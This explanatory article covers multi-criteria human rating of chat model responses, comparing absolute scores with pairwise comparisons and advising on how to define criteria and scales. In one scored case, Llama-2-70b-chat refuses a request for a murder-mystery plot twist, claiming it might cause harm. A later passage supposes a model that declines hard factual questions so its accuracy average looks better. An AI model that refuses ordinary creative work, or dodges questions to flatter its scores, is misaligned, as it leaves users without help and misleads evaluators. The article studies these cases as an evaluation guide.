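# Multi-criteria human rating of chat model responses

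## What a multi-criteria rating is and when to use one

In multi-criteria human rating, people read a chat model's answers and score each one separately on several qualities, such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, usually on a five-point scale. Developers use the scores to compare models and identify a model's weaknesses, and many also train new models on them.

In a rating study, a model produces a response to a prompt, which is either the user's message or the whole conversation so far. A person, called the rater, then scores the response on each criterion. A criterion is one quality of the response, and the score is the number the rater picks for it. The rubric lists the criteria and describes what earns each score. The result is an absolute rating because the rater scores each response on a fixed scale rather than picking a winner.

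Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a collection of rated responses from the chip maker NVIDIA, printed the instructions they gave their raters, and one example there is short enough to follow in full. The prompt contains a paragraph about "Lay It All on Me", a song by the British band Rudimental, and asks whether the paragraph makes any religious comments, yes or no. One response is the single word "No". The other is a full sentence. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and these are the reference scores on four of the criteria:

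| Criterion | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |

Both responses are true and easy to follow, so they score the same on correctness and coherence. The full sentence scores one point lower on helpfulness, presumably because the prompt asked for a yes or a no. The verbosity score describes how wordy a response is, not how good it is, and runs from 0 (as terse as possible) to 4 (long-winded). Adding up all the scores would rank the worse answer higher, with 13 points against 12.

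Another example in the same instructions pairs a prompt about preventing and treating eczema with a response that recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance to clean the soul. The response gets 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence. A single overall score would have hidden that it is readable but wrong.

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If a base model receives a question, it may answer it or add more questions, since either is a plausible continuation. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes the usual way to turn a base model into a chat model. Developers first train the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model then writes several responses to each new instruction, people or another model judge them, and the developers use those judgements to adjust the original model. Often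 they do this through a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the judgements.

A model's training regime is the set of conditions it was trained under, including the kinds of input, the settings and the numerical precision. Giving a base model a chat question takes it outside that regime, as does leaving out the markers that separate speakers in a conversation or rounding a model's internal numbers much more coarsely than in training. The model may still respond normally, or its response may be degraded (usable but worse than normal) or broken (such as endless repetition or text in the wrong language). Base models can score much lower than their finished counterparts even on simple criteria. In a small human evaluation in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), the finished models outscored the base models by 0.86 points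 on fluency and 1 point on relevance, on a scale from 1 to 5.

### References, comparisons and absolute scores

The cheapest way to judge a response is to have a program compare it with a reference answer written in advance, for instance by counting the words they share. This works for questions with one right answer and reasonably well for translation, but badly for open requests. Zhang, Mai and colleagues give an example in *HELM Instruct* (February 2024), a test framework from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. A user wants an idea for the weekend, and the reference answer is about sports. A response that suggests dinner with friends gets a very low score, though nothing is wrong with it. The same problem arises in conversation, because a dialogue can continue in many acceptable ways and a test set typically contains only one of them. Smith, Hsu and colleagues therefore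 treat human raters as indispensable for judging conversation in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022).

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public example, has internet users chat with two models at once and vote. To turn thousands of votes into a ranking, analysts commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength *p*ᵢ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

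*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

Multiply every strength by ten and all these probabilities stay the same. The strengths have meaning only relative to one another.

Zhang and colleagues argue for absolute ratings because a relative rating shows which model is preferred but not how well it performs. When they wrote, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had a rating of 1162 on Chatbot Arena, higher than a smaller open model, Vicuna-33B. That rating didn't show whether GPT-4 made things up in 1% of its responses or in 50%, or whether it typically covered 90% of a question or 40%. They also object that a single verdict combines qualities that can conflict. For example, one response to a question about smelly gym shoes offers two quick tips, and another gives a long list of steps with explanations. A reader who wants detail will prefer the list and a reader in a hurry will prefer the tips, but a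 vote for "the better response" doesn't record the reason for the choice.

The argument is right about relative scores, but HELM Instruct only partly fills the gap. Its five criteria are helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The completeness score partly answers the question of 90% or 40%. HELM Instruct has no separate criterion for factual accuracy, and even if it had one, an average on a five-point scale would not be an error rate. Measuring how often a model invents facts requires counting the invented facts.

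The design is still a good template. Zhang and colleagues used seven sets of prompts, six of them from an existing test called AlpacaEval, and drew 100 prompts at random from any set that had more. Four models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and a model from Cohere. Two groups of people and two models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then scored every response on all five criteria. One group of people was hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online jobs) and the other through the data company Scale AI, and each group gave two ratings per response. Each criterion was a multiple-choice question whose five options stood for the scores 1 to 5. On Mechanical Turk, the two ratings of a response cost $0.76 plus fees.

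Rating each criterion separately produced a profile of each model. Averaged over all four groups of raters, which included both people and models, Claude v1.3 came first on understandability and harmlessness, often by a narrow margin, while GPT-4's strengths were helpfulness and completeness. Several models scored near the top of the scale on understandability, but all had more room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness. A ranking by votes could not have shown this. The models date from 2023, so their scores are now useful only as a demonstration of the method.

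### Why rewards from comparisons drift between prompts

The HelpSteer2 team raised a related objection that matters to anyone who trains a reward model. Suppose such a model gives a reward *r*(*x*, *y*) to response *y* for prompt *x*. Training on pairwise comparisons assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response *A* to response *B* is

*P*(*A* over *B*) = σ( *r*(*x*, *A*) − *r*(*x*, *B*) ),

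where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Now add to every reward some quantity *f*(*x*) that depends on the prompt alone. Both rewards in the bracket rise by *f*(*x*), the difference is what it was before, and so is every prediction. The training data therefore cannot fix *f*(*x*). It may be 0 for one prompt and 50 for the next. As Wang and colleagues put it, a response with reward 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response with reward 2 on another. A reward model that learns to predict absolute ratings does not have this freedom, because a 4 has the same description for every prompt.

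In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained their best reward model on comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Its rewards ranged from −33.50 to 2.654, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse. Rewards from their models trained on ratings typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. A developer can use a model trained on ratings to discard all training examples below some threshold. With rewards from comparisons, the developer can only pick the best of several responses to the same prompt.

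Human comparisons can also produce a winner when both responses are wrong. In one example from the HelpSteer2-Preference instructions, the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the two responses, 8 pm and 10 pm, are both wrong. HelpSteer2-Preference had to add the option "Neither response is valid" so that raters would not pick a winner from such pairs.

### The case for comparisons

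People are often worse at scoring items than at comparing them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people in each. In each experiment, some participants gave a number for each item, while others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. People who estimated the areas of circles got the order wrong 18% of the time, against 6% for people who compared circles directly. For distances between cities, the error rates were 46% and 17%. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks.

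Two of those tasks resemble the rating of chat responses: judging advertising taglines on originality, clarity and relevance, and judging how well images fit a search query. Neither has a true answer, so the researchers measured how often participants contradicted one another. Comparisons had a smaller advantage here, with contradiction rates of 29% against 31% for scores on taglines, and 22% against 27% on images. A comparison also yields less information than a score, one bit at most. Shah and colleagues calculated how this affects accuracy. With *n* scores spread evenly over *d* items, the expected squared error per item is *d*σ²/*n*, where σ² is here the variance of the noise in a single score. The error from *n* comparisons depends on *d* and *n* in the same way. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how noisy a single judgement is under each, and they advise trying both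 on a few items with known answers before choosing.

*Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than scores, apparently with a language model as the judge. Even so, the judge picked the better of two responses only 55.1% of the time when the two differed by one quality step.

The most direct evidence on human ratings of chat responses comes from the HelpSteer2 follow-up. Raters scored two responses to a prompt on the usual criteria, then said which was better and whether it was slightly, clearly or much better. They could not choose a tie. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons pick up differences too fine for a five-point scale.

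They probably do, though 45.5% overstates it. Three raters who each had to pick a side at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Some pairs had four or five raters, and the team kept only the three most similar verdicts, which makes chance unanimity more likely. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.878 for the comparisons and 0.791 for helpfulness scores. But the figure for the comparisons was only 0.489 before the team removed outlying verdicts and undecided pairs.

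Helpfulness scores and comparisons worked about equally well as training data. A reward model trained on the scores got 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on comparisons got 92.7. Training on scores first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

Bansal and colleagues collected human scores from 1 to 7 for single responses, separately collected human comparisons of the same responses, and checked whether the response with the higher score also won the comparison. The two methods disagreed on about 60% of 500 pairs, mostly because of ties. In 45% of the pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods gave opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs, but that is a third of the pairs in which both gave a winner. In one case, the raters who compared responses liked one for being dense, while the raters who scored it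 marked it down for being dense and for straying from the instructions.

The conflict also affected the results for whole models. Bansal and colleagues improved a small model, Alpaca-7B, by having it write 64 responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. One version used a reward model trained on scores, and the other used one trained on comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the training judgements for both. People then judged the responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared responses, the version trained on comparisons gained 11.2 percentage points over plain Alpaca and the version trained on scores gained 5.3. When they scored responses, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. The last two numbers are too close to call a reversal, but switching the evaluation from comparisons to scores eliminated a lead of about six points.

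Comparisons also have an advantage when ratings are collected at different times, because raters differ in severity and the pool of raters changes. A 3.8 from last spring may not match a 3.8 from today. Smith and colleagues note that researchers who use absolute scores often have to rate the old models again alongside the new one. They tested five ways of having people evaluate conversations, and none was best in every case. Comparing single replies worked well for models that clearly differed in how fitting their replies were. Comparing whole conversations worked better when differences only emerged over several turns. Surprisingly, scoring one model at a time did well for similar models that differed slightly in quality, such as two sizes of the same system.

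Pairwise comparisons handle rare, severe failures worst, because a gibberish response loses one comparison, just as a slightly clumsy one does. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, demonstrated this by adding long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-generating systems. The pairwise ranking hardly changed. On two measures of distance from the correct text, the damaged systems fell to near the bottom, but the ranking on a third measure, based on shared characters, changed about as little as the pairwise one. The experiment involved no human raters, so it tested only how the scores are calculated.

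The same arithmetic applies to five-point averages. If 5% of responses break and each one's rating falls from 5 to 1, the mean drops by only 0.2. But with five-point ratings, the 1s remain in the data, so anyone can count the failures.

Ties are the other weakness. Levtsov and Ustalov found that a ranking needs many more comparisons to stabilize when ties are frequent. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), three native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked a model rater's judgments. They disagreed with the model mostly about what counts as a tie. When neither the person nor the model called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time.

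### HelpSteer3 and the move away from criterion scores

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) dropped the separate scores used earlier in NVIDIA's series and instead asked raters to write two to ten sentences on how helpful a response was. Each comment had to begin by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so it still gave an overall rating on a five-level scale. Raters commented on 81,642 responses, and other people rewrote 14,461 of them to fix what the comments had criticised.

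Wang and colleagues needed more detail than a rating provides because they wanted to train one model to criticise responses and another to repair them. A low correctness score, such as 2, does not show where the mistake is in a response of several thousand words, so a model cannot learn to repair the mistake from the score alone.

A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses comparisons instead. More than 6,400 raters judged 40,476 pairs of responses, scoring each pair from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and giving a reason in a sentence or two. Raters of science prompts needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and others were fluent in one of 13 languages besides English. The team wanted to train reward models on harder and more varied work than earlier collections covered, including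 tasks such as storytelling where no program can check the result.

So the change of format reflects a change of purpose. Both datasets exist to train models, and neither is needed to measure how good any model is. The new format also didn't remove raters' habits. Raters from one supplier mostly gave firm verdicts, near −2 or +2, while scores from the supplier for the multilingual prompts clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from how the suppliers trained their raters, or from easier prompts.

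Criterion scores predate chat models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had people score summaries of online posts on a seven-point scale, with written descriptions for some of the levels. For example, a summary earned 7 for accuracy only if it had no incorrect statements or misleading implications. OpenAI's guidelines for book summaries, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), kept coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria. Rating sets for general chat followed in 2023. Open Assistant's volunteers scored responses for helpfulness, creativity and humour, among other things, while UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of human raters. The first HelpSteer had one person rate each response on five criteria, and HelpSteer2 (2024) used at least three raters per response. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization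 in RLHF* (2026) still includes four of the older definitions, for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, among its prompts. Newer rubrics cover other qualities too. *MENLO* (2025) uses a five-point rubric to judge whether responses in 47 languages read as if a native speaker had written them.

### Which method to use

If a question has one right answer, a program should check responses against a reference so that raters can work on other questions. If a team only has to choose between two decent versions of a model, pairwise comparison is usually quicker and picks up smaller differences. Pairwise comparison is also usually better for qualities that nobody can describe well enough to write a scale for.

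Absolute ratings on several criteria are the method to use for finding out how good responses are, which criteria they fall short on, and how many are unusable. They are also the method to use for testing a model outside its training regime, because raters comparing two broken responses still tend to pick a winner. In these tests, the same raters should also score some of the model's normal responses in the same sessions, so that a change of raters can't explain a drop in scores.

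A study should collect both criterion scores and an overall preference if resources allow, in the order HelpSteer2 used. The rater sees two responses to one prompt, scores each on every criterion, and then says which is better. Wang and colleagues found in early tests that rating the two responses in sequence gave better-calibrated scores, and *MENLO* reports a similar gain for model raters that see both responses at once. Asking for the preference adds one question per pair.

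## Choosing and defining the criteria

A team has to define each criterion it chooses, because published rubrics use the same word for different qualities. Two studies that both report a "coherence" score, for example, may not have measured the same thing. Rubrics also use different words for the same quality.

### Three sets side by side

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced just-eval-instruct, a test with 1,000 prompts and six criteria. GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary prompts on every criterion except safety, and ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to the other 200, which were meant to provoke harmful responses. HELM Instruct and the first HelpSteer dataset each have five criteria. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people in the United States rate some 37,000 responses on that dataset's criteria.

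The three sets line up roughly like this, with HELM Instruct's criteria placed by name:

| What the rater judges | just-eval-instruct | HELM Instruct | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use to the user | Helpfulness: addresses the query and assists the user | Helpfulness | Helpfulness: how useful the response is overall |
| Truth | Factuality: the information is accurate | None | Correctness: no mistakes or invented facts, and nothing required is missing |
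| Coverage | Depth: thorough and detailed | Completeness | Part of correctness |
| Ease of following | Clarity: well structured, with clear and coherent ideas | Understandability | Coherence: consistent, easy to follow, free of repetition |
| Length | None | Conciseness | Verbosity: from terse to long-winded, given what the user expects |
| Level of language | None | None | Complexity: from words a child knows to an expert's |
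| Tone | Engagement: natural and human-like in conversation | None | None |
| Harm | Safety: no offensive, biased or harmful content | Harmlessness | None |

Correctness is broader than factuality because it also covers whether the response did what the prompt asked. An example from the HelpSteer guidelines shows the difference. The prompt contains a paragraph about blue light and eye damage and asks for a two-sentence summary. One response only copies the paragraph's first sentence. It gets 1 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 4, although nothing in it contradicts the paragraph. It would presumably score near the top on factuality alone. A low correctness average can therefore mean that a model makes things up or that it leaves things out, and a developer would fix those problems differently.

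Lin and colleagues use "depth" to mean thoroughness and detail, while Wang and colleagues use "intellectual depth" to mean complexity, or whether writing the response takes an expert. A long beginner's guide to gravity, for example, has plenty of detail but little complexity. The complexity criterion also mixes expertise with writing style, because the guidelines describe it mainly through vocabulary and sentence structure. An expert who explains a hard idea in plain words therefore gets a low score.

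HelpSteer's definition of coherence rules out repeated information, but its descriptions of the individual scores never mention repetition. A broken response that repeats one clear sentence forty times violates the definition, yet it fits the description of a 4 fairly well because it is clear, consistent and easy to follow. Raters have to guess whether to follow the definition or the score description. The same response also gets the highest verbosity score, which applies whether the length comes from repetition or from rich detail.

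Raters can disagree even about criteria with plain names. In HELM Instruct, the groups of raters disagreed most on understandability and conciseness. Some of this may come from differences in the instructions, since Zhang and colleagues gave the human raters guidelines and marked examples but, to save money, gave the models only the questions.

### What researchers measure and what they call it

Researchers were already using criteria inconsistently before current chat models. In *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, Liang and Li (2021) read 105 chatbot papers from 2016 to 2020 and counted more than 27 criteria. Only a few papers used exactly the same ones. By their reading, nearly half of the papers that reported "fluency" had measured grammar or naturalness, and half of those that reported "coherence" had measured relevance, consistency or whether the chatbot kept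 to the context.

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation details from 14,171 papers presented at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They analysed the 3,334 papers that dealt with open-ended text generation, such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. They found 7,418 differently written names for criteria and used a language model to sort them into 117 categories.

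The figure of 7,418 overstates the disorder, because it counts "fluency" and "Fluency" as two names. The sorting used only the names, not the papers' definitions, so it would miss the misuse that Liang and Li found and understate the disorder.

In human evaluations, fluency was the most common category, with 806 papers, followed by relevance to the input with 805, factual truth with 778 and correctness with 694. Fluency went by that name in 746 of its 806 uses, while factual truth was called "factuality" in only 100 of 778. The most frequent of its other names was "factual consistency". Helpfulness comes first in all three sets above, but it is not among the ten most common categories in human evaluations. It is in the top ten for model raters, as part of a category called usefulness.

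Dialogue researchers use fluency as a criterion far less often than they once did, which Yang and colleagues attribute to better models. If nearly every response is fluent, fluency scores no longer distinguish one model from another. A team comparing finished chat models can reasonably drop the criterion, but a team studying base models, or models it suspects are damaged, should keep it.

### Criteria where more is not better

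Factuality and clarity are rated from bad to good, but verbosity and complexity scores describe the response, and the best score depends on the request. A verbosity of 0 suited the yes-or-no question about the song, but a 3 may suit a request for a tutorial. HelpSteer raters judge verbosity against what the user expects, so two responses of equal length can get different scores on different prompts.

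Wang and colleagues collected neutral descriptions so that they could train a model on responses labelled with those scores and let users request a particular level. Requesting higher verbosity raised the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

HELM Instruct treats a more concise response as better, but a more concise response can be less complete, as in the two responses about gym shoes. Averaging the conciseness and completeness scores could hide that a response is too short for its request.

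It is better to ask raters whether the length suits the request, on a scale from "much too short" through "about right" to "much too long". The team should report how many responses fall at each point. An average would be misleading, because a model that is too short half the time and too long the other half would average "about right".

Some criteria are also desirable only for certain tasks. In just-eval-instruct, a "robotic or boring" reply scores low on engagement, but a person who wants a table of tax rates may not mind a robotic one. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to the creativity and humour scores in Open Assistant, the 2023 volunteer dataset. Creativity helps in a story, makes no difference when sorting texts into categories, and can make a business letter worse. In Open Assistant, responses with more humour had slightly lower quality scores.

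### Two scored cases

Lin and colleagues tested whether a base model could act as an assistant without further training. They put general instructions and three sample questions with answers before the user's question, then compared the results with those of finished chat models. Two of their comparisons come with complete scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4 gave every score and a short reason for each.

One user asked whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name. The finished model, Mistral-7b-Instruct, said it had not, while the base version of Mistral-7b correctly answered that the company became Meta Platforms in October 2021. Another user wanted an original twist for a murder mystery. Llama-2-70b-chat refused, saying murder mysteries might cause harm, and proposed a scavenger hunt instead, while its base version listed ten twists.

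| Response | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook did not change its name | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Facebook became Meta | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Refusal to suggest a twist | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Ten plot twists | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The false answer about Facebook and the needless refusal have the same average, 2.4. Only the separate scores show that the first misinforms the user and the second fails to help. The false answer's 5 for clarity is correct under the definition, since GPT-4 called the answer easy to understand "despite being incorrect".

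The refusal shows how one fault can affect several scores. GPT-4 gave it 4 for clarity, commenting that it was well structured and coherent but did not address the query, and made the same complaint when giving it 3 for engagement. Whether a response answers the question belongs under helpfulness. The usual fix is to state in each definition what the rater should ignore, for example, "Judge only how easy the text is to follow, even if it does not answer the question."

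Human annotators approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's reasons, but a person could accept every reason quoted above and still think the score given with it was wrong.

### The overall score and its parts

GPT-4 gave the false Facebook answer a 1 for both helpfulness and factuality because the information was incorrect, so one mistake counts twice in the average. This happens whenever a team averages an overall criterion with its own components, as Lin and colleagues did when they combined all six criteria into a single score for each model.

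HelpSteer defines helpfulness as an overall judgment of the response, and Wang and colleagues propose the other four criteria as its components. Together, the four account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness scores. The remaining 27% is partly noise, but it may also reflect qualities that raters valued and the four criteria didn't cover, such as tact. This is a good reason to ask raters for an overall score as well as component scores.

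The components also contain information that the overall score lacks. Wang and colleagues retrained their model several times, leaving out one criterion each time. Without correctness, its score fell from 7.54 to 6.92 on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. This was the largest drop for any single criterion. Without helpfulness, it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy (0.575, up from 0.561). That gain is small enough to be chance, but it fits the worry that training for helpfulness alone can reduce accuracy.

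An evaluation should report the overall score separately and never average it with the component scores. If the team needs a single number, it should use the overall score, because the rater has already weighed the components for that request.

### When a criterion does not apply

GPT-4's factuality scores for the murder-mystery responses also make little sense. It gave the plot twists a 5, explaining that they contained no factual information but were plausible and relevant. It gave the refusal a 3, explaining that it offered no factual information related to the query but contained no errors. GPT-4 found no facts to check in either response, yet scored them two points apart.

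If raters have to score factuality even where it doesn't apply, two equally accurate models can get different averages on a large test. Suppose both models average 4 for factuality on 60 factual prompts, and the test also has 40 requests for fiction. One model writes the stories and gets a 5 for factuality each time, while the other refuses and gets a 3. Their overall factuality averages are then 4.4 and 3.6. If raters could choose "not applicable" for the fiction, both averages would be 4.0.

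Raters who can't mark a criterion as not applicable must still give it a score, and different raters will choose different numbers. *Anthropic Claude 3.5 Haiku*, a page in AWS's documentation for its cloud service Bedrock, includes a prompt for a model rater that avoids this problem. The rater checks whether the response met every explicit request and answers "Yes", "No" or "Not applicable". "Yes" becomes 1, "No" becomes 0, and "Not applicable" becomes NaN, the code that programs use for a missing number, so it isn't counted as a low or middling score.

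The rule for when the option applies should depend on whether the response makes a checkable claim about the real world. A creative prompt alone is not enough, because the response can still make such a claim. The refusal made one when it said that murder mysteries can have a negative effect on people's emotions.

Letting raters decide whether a criterion applies also carries a risk. If a model declines hard factual questions and raters mark factuality "not applicable", those refusals drop out of the factuality average, and the model looks more accurate than one that tried to answer. The team should mark the prompts that call for facts before rating begins, and report how often raters chose "not applicable" for each model's responses to them.

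### Checklists for each prompt

General criteria have the same definitions for every prompt, which makes them easy to write and reuse. But a rater who doesn't know the subject may not notice errors or omissions in a fluent response. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with model raters. If the rubric only requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, a model may give a high score to a polished answer that says customers have 60 days to return a purchase, when the shop's policy allows 30 for electronics.

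The alternative is a separate checklist for each prompt. *HealthBench* (2025) uses checklists for questions about health. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) uses them for 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, reworded from Reddit posts. Each *HelpBench* item is a statement that the response either meets or doesn't, worth one, two, three or five points. A response earns points for including what it should include and for avoiding what it should avoid. Its score is the points earned divided by the points available.

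A checklist can catch flaws that ratings for general qualities might miss, as one of the questions shows. A user destroys sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted vault, deleting the password and running a shredding program on the vault, and asks whether all this is necessary. Moving a file into the vault leaves an ordinary deleted copy outside it, which recovery software may be able to restore. One response called the method "thorough" and discussed it under neat headings, but never mentioned this flaw. Many raters would probably have scored the response well for clarity and depth, but it got 24 out of 43 points (55.8%) on the checklist.

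Content and delivery need separate totals. Six of the fourteen items concern delivery, such as tone and not overloading the user, and the response earned all 13 points for these but only 11 out of 30 for content. It gained three points for putting the most important information first, because it opened with its main mistake. Under the scoring rules, a serious error at the start can satisfy that item just as the right answer can.

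Writing the checklists takes a lot of expert effort. One researcher drafted each checklist from their own expertise, official support pages and tests, sometimes starting from a language model's draft. A second expert then checked it, which often meant more research and extensive changes. Everyone involved had more than ten years' experience in the field. The checklists also go out of date as apps change their menus and features.

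In return, experts exercise their judgement only once, before any rating, and each later decision is much simpler. When Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the finished checklists, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.96 for content and 0.78 for delivery. Meiklejohn and colleagues had adjusted the instructions until the match stopped improving, so these figures may somewhat overstate the agreement. Gemini's scores for responses from 18 chat models averaged 82%, but 14% of the responses scored below 65%.

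A checklist covers only what its writers thought of. It can penalise a common misconception, but new bad advice lowers the score only if it happens to match an item. HelpBench's items also cover only security, so relationship advice in a response to someone who is being stalked doesn't affect the score.

Checklist scores also can't be compared across prompts. A blank response makes no mistakes, so on the vault question it would get the 18 points for things to avoid, or 42% of the total. Another HelpBench question asks why using a special entry point called a bridge hides the fact that someone is using Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. That question has the same six delivery items, so a blank response would get 18 of 34 points, or 53%, which was the average score for real responses from all the models on the vault question.

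It is still fair to compare models on the same set of prompts, but not to compare a model's scores on different sets, because the items differ in number, weight and difficulty. A clarity score of 4 at least has the same description in every set, even if raters don't always apply it the same way.

Awarding points for avoiding mistakes gives credit to a blank response. This is a serious problem when testing models that may break, because gibberish would get most of those points too. Subtracting points for mistakes instead would bring a blank response down to zero, but Meiklejohn and colleagues decided against this because they wanted every score to be between 0 and 1. A simpler solution is to use general criteria for every prompt and add a short content checklist only where the answer depends on expert knowledge.

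### Settling the set

The following procedure takes a small team a few days, not counting any checklists.

1. Write down what decision the scores will inform. Then read 30 to 50 responses of the kind the raters will see, including some of the worst, and note every fault in plain words.
2. Group the faults. Give each group a name, a one-sentence definition and a sentence on what the rater should ignore.
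3. Check each criterion for the five properties that Roy and colleagues use, which they tested only with model raters but which suit human raters too. It should measure one thing. Its scoring conditions should not contradict one another. A rater should be able to judge it from the prompt, the response and any material supplied. The conditions for high and low scores should be concrete, and it should be clear when the criterion applies. HelpSteer's correctness fails on measuring one thing, because it combines truth with completeness.
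4. Mark each criterion as overall, descriptive or better when higher. Reword the descriptive ones so that raters judge whether the amount suits the request. Keep one overall criterion and leave it out of any average.
5. Decide when "not applicable" is allowed, and mark the prompts that call for facts.
6. Write content checklists for prompts where a rater without expert knowledge could miss a serious error.
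7. Ask two people who did not write the definitions to score about 20 responses separately. Where they differ by two points or more, find out how each of them read the definition, and rewrite it. If a second trial goes no better, drop the criterion or split it.
8. Fix the wording before the main study begins, and publish it in full with the results.

For a study that compares a chat model with a coarsely rounded copy of itself, the result might look like this:

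| Criterion | Definition | Ignore | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (overall) | How well the response does what the user wanted | Nothing | Never |
| Factuality | Whether its claims about the real world are true | Omissions and style | It makes no checkable claim |
| Completeness | Whether it covers everything the prompt asked for | Errors and extra material | Never |
| Clarity | How easy the text is to follow | Whether it is true or answers the question | Never |
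| Length | From much too short to much too long for the request, with repeated text counted as excess | Quality of the content | The text is unreadable |

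## Writing the scale for each criterion

Raters who share a definition of clarity can still disagree about whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4, so the scale has to make the difference between scores clear. Its design can also shift scores for reasons unrelated to the responses.

### How many points

Researchers usually rate generated text on a five-point scale, according to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that 82 of 147 studies (56%) used Likert scales, the common name for short rating scales of this kind. The evidence for using five points is weaker than the scale's popularity suggests.

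The largest body of data comes from survey research. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009) used the European Social Survey, which questioned about 50,000 people in 25 countries. After everyone answered the main questionnaire, random groups answered some questions again about an hour later, with different scales. The researchers used both sets of answers to estimate the quality of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's opinions and not from random error or the form of the question. Five-point scales gave higher quality than 7- or 11-point scales. But the five-point scales had a label on every point and the longer ones only at the ends, so the labels may account for some of the difference.

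Other evidence suggests that the number of options hardly matters. A World Bank blog describes an experiment in which 360 undergraduates responded to 60 statements on scales with 2 to 19 options, then did so again three weeks later. Their consistency did not depend on the number of options. In the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Leonard Simms argues that people can't use more than about six options, because the difference between "strongly agree" and "very strongly agree" is too fine for them. He has the same objection to sliders.

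Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ranges on material closer to chat. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items from six test sets three times, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The reliability of the twelve students' average, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. Averaging over twelve people averages out most of the noise, though. The same figures imply a reliability of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for one student, which is closer to what a study with two or three raters per response would get. Reliability was lowest on the middle range, so it did not rise or fall steadily as the range widened. Because the students could give fractions such as 3.5, the experiment compared ranges rather than numbers of levels.

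Five levels are a reasonable default, mainly because a team can usually write five distinct descriptions. If two neighbouring descriptions are nearly the same, the scale has too many levels.

The numbers printed beside the levels can also affect which level people choose. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews a survey experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, although the words at the ends were the same. The negative numbers made the low end look like the opposite of the quality rather than its absence. Negative numbers therefore suit a length scale, where −2 can mean much too short and +2 much too long, but not a factuality scale.

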